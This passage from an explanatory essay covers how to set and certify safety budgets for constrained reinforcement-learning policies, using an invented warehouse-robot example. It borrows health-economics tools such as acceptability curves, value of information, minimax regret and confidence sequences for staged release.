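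The most convincing reply is to keep the cost model for training and use human labels for the final test. The guarantee then applies to harm as people judge it, although it still depends on the raters. But human labels are expensive, so the test uses fewer answers and rejects good policies more often. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 3% and the team can afford 300 labelled answers. An exact test at the 5% level passes a model only if at most three of those answers are harmful. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would pass only about 65% of the time.

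## Choosing a safety budget when the curve is uncertain

An operator whose regulator has already fixed the budget uses a reward–cost curve to decide which policy meets it. A regulator, or a company setting its own limit, uses the curve to decide what the budget should be, and therefore how much harm is acceptable for a given reward.

Uncertainty matters more in the operator's decision because the budget is fixed. Going 3 units over it may bring a fine or an injury, while staying 3 units under it brings no comparable benefit. Spoor and colleagues cite Ray and colleagues (2019), who observe that safety requirements saturate. Once a system meets the threshold, further improvements don't make it any safer as the requirement defines safety. For someone still choosing the budget, every unit of harm counts, whether above or below a given limit.

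### Meeting a budget that someone else has set

In the invented robot example, the budget is 25 and each estimated cost has a standard error of 2. Suppose the team treats each true cost as normally distributed around its estimate with a standard deviation of 2. This Bayesian assumption amounts to knowing nothing useful about the costs before the test. The team can then calculate how likely each policy is to exceed the budget and the average excess, counting the excess as zero when the policy is within budget.

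| Policy (invented) | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | Chance that the true cost exceeds 25 | Expected overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 17 | 19 | 0.13% | 0.001 |
| D | 19 | 24 | 31% | 0.40 |
| E | 20 | 29 | 98% | 4.0 |

A and B are almost certainly within budget but earn less than C. A team that trusts the estimates picks D, while one that allows at most a 5% chance of exceeding the budget picks C, which also passes the usual certification test.

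Another approach is to put a price on the overshoot. If each unit of expected overshoot is as bad as losing $k$ units of reward, the team should pick the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat J_R(\pi)-k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d)\big].$$

E is best when $k$ is below about 0.28, D is best from there up to about 5, and C is best above that. The range for D is wide, so the team doesn't need to know $k$ precisely. If the penalty is instead fixed for any violation, regardless of its size, D is best when the penalty is between 1.5 and 6.5 units of reward.

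The chance limit is easier to audit, since nobody has to say how much reward a unit of harm is worth. But the limit still implies a value, which oddly depends on how long the team tests. Consider a policy that only just passes at 5% and earns 2 units more reward than the fallback. Its expected overshoot is about 0.042 after 100 test episodes and 0.013 after 1,080. Being indifferent between the two policies would mean valuing a unit of overshoot at about 48 units of reward in the first case and nearly 160 in the second, more than three times as much under the same 5% rule.

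The 31% for D also depends on the assumption about prior knowledge. If earlier policies from the same training method had true costs averaging 27, with a standard deviation of 2, combining those results with the test would give D an estimated cost of about 25.5 and a 64% chance of being over budget. A regulator who writes only "expected cost at most 25" therefore leaves it unclear whether D complies. The limit would be more useful if it also specified the confidence level, how to calculate it, and the conditions under which the team must collect its test episodes.

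### Minimax regret

Sometimes nobody can defend a probability distribution for the losses. cemmap's *Personalized patient care under uncertainty* (2024) makes this point about medicine, where "uncertainty" means more than clinicians making probabilistic instead of definite predictions. One rule that needs no probabilities is minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's regret is the gap between its result and the best result the team could have achieved if it had known the true losses.

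For the robot, let each true cost lie anywhere in its 95% interval, keep the rewards at their estimates, and set $k$ to 1.

| Choice (invented) | Worst case | Largest regret | Largest regret if E were not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | E costs only 25.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| D | D costs 27.9 and E only 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| E | E costs 32.9 and D meets the budget | 6.9 | – |

Minimax regret selects C, although D has the lowest expected penalty until $k$ reaches about 5. The rule is more cautious because it counts D's possible loss of 27.9 in full, however unlikely that loss is. Wider intervals would make it even more cautious.

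The last column shows that removing E from the list switches the minimax regret choice from C to D, even though the rule would never have chosen E. This is hard to justify to an operator, who could change the recommendation by adding or dropping a policy that nobody intends to deploy. Minimax regret seems most useful as a check on the other rules when the probabilities are little more than guesses.

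### Training to a stricter limit

A team can avoid much of this difficulty by training for a cost below the budget. With 100 test episodes, a policy needs a true cost of about 20, which is 5 units below the budget, to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at 95% confidence.

The estimated curve shows how much reward this margin gives up. If the operator is willing to mix policies, the curve gives a reward of 19.2 at a cost of 25 and 17.4 at a cost of 20, so the margin reduces reward by 1.8. With 400 test episodes, the margin halves to 2.5 and the loss falls to 0.8. Any error in the curve's slope carries over to these losses, and that error is large when the team has tested the policies on separate episodes.

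A stricter training limit doesn't always produce a lower cost. Spoor and colleagues trained a simulated robot to drive to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. All three of their methods had an average cost above the limit of 25. Two of the methods adjust the penalty on cost automatically, and they responded very differently to a stricter limit of 10.

| Method | Training limit | Mean cost | Mean reward |
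|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| PID controller | 25 | 30.8 | 24.7 |
| PID controller | 10 | 27.5 | 22.3 |

Gradient ascent, which raises the penalty in proportion to each violation, followed the limit closely but lost about one unit of reward for every unit of cost. The PID controller, which reacts to both the latest violation and the accumulated total, barely responded to the limit. Its policies exceeded a budget of 25 even when trained with a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration of this controller, so better settings might fix this.

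Tomilin and colleagues had more success with the one algorithm they trained at limits of 15, 25 and 35, which adapted reliably on all eight tasks. But another method in their benchmark, SACLag, finished with costs of 5.4 and 0.4 on two tasks where the limit was 25, and earned less reward there than a comparable method that used most of the budget. Tightening the limit further would make little sense in such a case. The relevant margin is the gap between the finished policy's measured cost and the budget, which the training limit controls only indirectly.

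### Setting the budget from the curve

Choosing a budget requires deciding how much reward to give up to avoid one unit of harm. Call this amount $w$. The best policy has the highest net reward, $J_R(\pi)-w\,J_C(\pi)$, and the best budget is that policy's harm, $J_C(\pi)$. On the estimated robot curve, the slopes between neighbouring policies are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Policy D is therefore best if $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, and C is best if $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

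The error in D's cost doesn't affect this choice if the estimates are unbiased. At a price of 0.3, the net reward is 0.9 lower if D's true cost is 3 units higher than estimated, and 0.9 higher if it is 3 units lower. These differences cancel in the expected value, but they wouldn't with a fixed budget.

People often put the budget where the curve seems to flatten, without stating an exchange rate between safety and performance. They still imply one, because they accept the slope on one side of the bend and reject the slope on the other. Stating the rate openly lets others dispute it. Tomilin and colleagues contrast self-driving vehicles, for which perfect safety is sometimes unattainable, with nuclear reactor control, which tolerates no margin for error. Operators in these two fields could reasonably choose very different budgets from the same curve.

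### Whether the difference has to be statistically significant

At a price of 0.3, D has an estimated net reward of 11.8 and C has 11.3. The difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 1.1, so it is far from statistically significant. Should a team that currently runs C switch to D?

Health economists have debated a similar question about medical treatments since Claxton (1999) answered it in *The irrelevance of inference*. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004) summarise the argument in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*. A health system wants the most health from limited resources, so it should decide whether to adopt a treatment now based on the treatment's expected value, not on significance tests or fixed error rates. Uncertainty still matters because it determines whether more research is worth paying for.

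The argument is strong, given its assumptions. Keeping C until D is significantly better gives up an expected 0.5 units of reward in every episode. The significance rule also favours whichever policy came first. If the team were already running D, it would keep D on the same data. Separate tests of reward and cost can also mislead. Fenwick and colleagues show that a treatment can have a 95% probability of being worth its price even when neither its effect nor its cost differs significantly from the alternative's.

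Developers tend to put forward policies with lucky estimates, which creates selection bias. Defenders of significance testing can reply that a demanding test offers some protection against this bias, but retesting the policies on new data addresses it more directly.

*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post on Claxton's paper, identifies two premises behind the argument, that the decision can't wait and that mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Both premises can be false for safety budgets.

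The first fails when a team can gather evidence before making an irreversible commitment. With the fixed budget of 25 and $k$ equal to 4, D has an expected net reward of 17.4 per episode and C has 17.0. Suppose the team could learn D's true cost during the first tenth of the deployment, whichever policy it was running.

| Plan (invented, $k=4$) | Average net reward per episode |
|---|---|
| Commit to D permanently | 17.4 |
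| Run C first, then choose | 18.3 |
| Run D first, then choose | 18.4 |

If the team can withdraw D later, starting with D is slightly better, as the expected values suggest. If it can't, starting with C is much better than committing to D. The team doesn't need a significance test to conclude this, but it has to compare whole plans, including the plan to wait, rather than policies as if it could choose only once. Griffin (2010), in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, likewise gives the consequences of adopting a technology early as one reason to take uncertainty into account.

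The second premise fails when some people bear the harm and others receive the benefit. A public health system spends a shared budget on the population it serves, so adding up gains and losses has some justification. But a warehouse operator keeps the extra reward from D, while the people walking between the shelves take the extra risk. The operator's expected gain doesn't compensate them, and they haven't agreed to $w$, the exchange rate between their injuries and deliveries used in the calculation.

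Mayo (1985) argues in *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* that the public has had too little representation in decisions about hazards such as nuclear technology and toxic waste. Choosing a confidence level or a penalty is one of those decisions, although it looks like a technical detail. When a budget exists to protect third parties, it seems fair to put the burden of proof on whoever gains from the risk, and a 5% chance limit does that. The case is weaker if current practice causes more harm than the policy that would replace it.

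Claxton's rule seems right for setting a budget when the same people share the gains and the harm and the decision can be reversed. The rule is a poor reason for an operator to treat an estimate of 24 as compliance with a limit of 25.

### Showing an uncertain choice to decision-makers

Health economists show this kind of uncertainty with a *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*. For each amount a payer might spend on a unit of health, the curve gives the probability that a treatment is worth its cost. For the robot, we can replace that amount with the reward we would give up to avoid one unit of harm. The table gives the probability that each policy has the highest net reward, assuming independent normal errors in both reward and cost.

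| Price per unit of harm (invented) | A | B | C | D | E | Highest expected net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | under 1% | 25% | 74% | E |
| 0.3 | 0% | 1% | 24% | 52% | 24% | D |
| 0.5 | 3% | 25% | 44% | 25% | 3% | C |
| 0.7 | 27% | 41% | 27% | 6% | 0% | B |

At a price of 0.7, B is the best choice on the evidence, even though there is a 59% chance that one of the other policies is better. B has the highest expected net reward and is more likely to be the best than any other single policy.

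When a single treatment is compared with an alternative, the curve starts at the probability that the treatment saves money, because health is given no value at that point. It levels off at the probability that the treatment improves health. One example from Fenwick and colleagues starts at 21% and levels off at 88%. The curve can also fall, because a treatment that saves money but worsens health becomes less attractive as the value of health rises. The robot's curve for D against C falls from 99.8%, when harm is given no weight, and levels off at about 4%, the probability that D causes less harm than C. Fenwick and colleagues note that people often wrongly assume the curve always starts at zero, always approaches 100%, always rises, and is a cumulative distribution function.

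The word "probability" also causes confusion. Fenwick and colleagues explain that only a Bayesian analysis, with some prior assumption, gives the probability that a treatment is cost-effective. A conventional analysis gives a p-value at each price, and the curve of p-values is the mirror image of the acceptability curve. Briggs (2003) describes Daniel Heitjan's observation that analysts commonly label the curve as a probability even when they have used conventional methods.

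The option most likely to be best can have a lower expected net reward than another option. Suppose a new policy has a net reward of 13 with a probability of 60% and 5 with a probability of 40%, while the existing policy has a certain net reward of 11. The new policy is probably better, but its expected net reward is only 9.8. For this reason, health economists also draw an *acceptability frontier*. NCPE, the Irish body that assesses the cost-effectiveness of medicines, defines it by the option with the highest expected net benefit at each threshold. The frontier shows the probability that this option is the best. *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions* (Barton, Briggs and Fenwick, 2008) uses a template based on normal distributions to explain the counterintuitive shapes that can arise with several options.

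According to OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve*, these displays appear in the methods guidance of NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service in England, and in the recommendations of an expert panel in the United States. A safety regulator could ask for the same table, plus the probability that each policy exceeds the proposed budget. It should also ask for the expected loss from a wrong choice, because a 59% chance of being wrong matters little if the alternatives are only slightly better.

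### Budgets for bad episodes

A limit on expected cost allows some very harmful episodes if the others are mild enough. A budget can instead apply to the high-cost tail of the distribution, for example by requiring that at most 10% of episodes have a cost above 50.

Ek, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Learning Pareto-Efficient Decisions with Confidence*, build a whole frontier this way. For each option, they calculate a lower bound on every outcome so that, with a stated probability, a new case's outcomes are all at or above their bounds. They count harm as a negative outcome, so its lower bound gives an upper bound on harm. One option dominates another if its bounds are at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one.

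The bounds come from past data in four steps:

1. Split the data in half and use one half to fit a model that predicts a low quantile of each outcome. With two outcomes and 80% confidence, this is the 10% quantile of each.
2. On the other half, measure how far each actual outcome falls below its prediction.
3. Weight these shortfalls by the inverse of the probability that the old decision rule would have chosen the option in question.
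4. Lower the predictions by a high quantile of the weighted shortfalls.

The guarantee holds even if the model in the first step is poor, but the bounds will be looser. For the robot, if rewards and costs are roughly normal, D has a reward of at least 12.6 and a cost of at most 49.6 in at least 80% of episodes. In the invented example, all five policies have the same spread, so their bounds form a frontier with the same shape as the original. A tail budget changes the choice only when some policies are more variable than others. If 10% of C's episodes cost more than 55 and 10% of D's cost more than 45, a tail limit of 50 would allow D and rule out C, whatever their averages.

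Ek and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with five options and 1,000 past cases. When the data contained no examples of an option in a given context, the method set its bound to the worst possible outcome. This is cautious, but readers could mistake an untested option for a bad one. They also used a study of 6,322 Tennessee pupils whose schools had randomly assigned them to small classes, regular classes, or regular classes with a teaching assistant, and combined the real test scores with simulated costs. For one group of pupils, all three options were on the frontier at 80% confidence. For another, regular classes with an assistant were dominated. The best budget may therefore depend on where the operator will use the system.

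The guarantee holds on average across contexts, so a bound could fail more often on crowded floors and less often on quiet ones. The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change in an unknown way, or if the team has to estimate the old decision rule and estimates it badly.

The guarantee also holds only on average over repeated tests. In the simplest version, with 99 episodes and one outcome, the 90% ceiling is the tenth-highest cost. In nearly half of all tests, more than 10% of future episodes will exceed that ceiling. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of episodes have a cost above 50 should use an exact binomial test. With 100 episodes, a policy passes if no more than four have a cost above 50.

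### What another test is worth

The team can often reduce its uncertainty by testing for longer, and it can use decision theory to calculate how much the extra information is worth. With the fixed budget of 25 and $k$ equal to 10, the team would currently choose C. If it learned D's true cost, it would find D within budget 69% of the time, switch to D, and gain 2 units of reward. Including the few cases where D is slightly over budget but still worth choosing, the information is worth about 1.4 units per deployed episode. With $k$ equal to 1, it would be worth only 0.06 units, because the team would already choose D and would rarely learn anything that changed that choice.

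Real tests don't reveal the true cost, but even a short one captures much of the value.

| Extra test episodes for D (invented, $k=10$) | Expected gain per deployed episode |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 300 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited | 1.42 |

If the operator plans 10,000 episodes, the first 100 extra tests are worth about 66 units of reward each. The next 200 are worth about 17 each, and the 600 after that less than 4 each. Testing should stop when the drawbacks of another test, including any harm done during it, outweigh its value.

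A value-of-information analysis uses both the probability of a wrong decision and the resulting loss, so Fenwick and colleagues treat the acceptability curve as only one step in the analysis. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* reports that such methods have led to pilot studies and to funding from NICE and other British research bodies.

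On a fixed test at 95% confidence, an estimate of 24 would pass after about 1,080 episodes. But if D's true cost is 24, the estimate will be higher than that half the time, so a team that wants an 80% chance of passing needs about 2,470 episodes. The rule that subtracts 10 units of reward for each unit of expected overshoot is much less cautious and would accept an estimate of 24 after about 200 episodes.

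Medical researchers plan trials in a similar way. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, explains that a trial using a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of a significant result when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors. (The robot's one-sided test needs about 2.5.) He warns against also requiring the estimate to be at least as large as the effect assumed in planning. An estimate falls short of the true value half the time, so this would cut the chance of success from 80% to 50%. A regulator would make the same mistake by telling the robot team to plan for a cost of 24 and then requiring both a pass and a measured cost of 24 or less.

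### Staged release and monitoring

The team can release D to a small part of the fleet and expand its use as evidence accumulates, instead of running thousands of tests in advance. This keeps the decision reversible and collects data under real conditions. But it also exposes people to a policy that may exceed the safety budget, so it is suitable only when the harm from any one episode is limited.

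The team will want to check the results repeatedly, and ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid for that. If it calculates a 95% interval after each of five equal batches, there is a 14% chance that at least one interval misses the true cost. With ten batches the chance is 19%, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue. A team that stops as soon as the results look good will therefore approve too many unsafe policies.

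A *confidence sequence* solves this by using intervals wide enough to contain the true cost at every check simultaneously, with 95% probability. One standard version, for costs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, has a margin after $n$ episodes of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(n\rho^2+1)}{n^2\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{n\rho^2+1}}{0.05}}.$$

The team chooses $\rho$ in advance to set the number of episodes at which the margin is tightest compared with an ordinary interval. The figures below use $\rho^2=0.008$, which puts that number at about 1,000.

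| Episodes so far (invented) | Ordinary 95% margin | Margin valid at every check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The team could expand the release once the whole interval is below 25 and withdraw the policy once the whole interval is above 25. If D's true cost is 24, it would typically take about 3,900 episodes to qualify for expansion. A policy with a true cost of 29 would typically run for about 260 episodes before withdrawal, causing roughly 1,000 units of harm beyond what the budget allows. If that is too much, the team can use a lower confidence level for withdrawal than for expansion, since wrongly withdrawing a safe policy loses only some reward.

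Monitoring works best for frequent, moderate harms that show up immediately. An accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes will probably not occur in the first 3,900, and some injuries come to light only months later. A running average also reacts slowly to change. If a policy's cost averages 20 for 4,000 episodes and then 30 after conditions worsen, the overall average takes another 4,000 episodes to reach 25. The team should therefore track recent episodes separately, with their own allowance for repeated checks, and start a new sequence whenever it changes the policy or where the policy operates.
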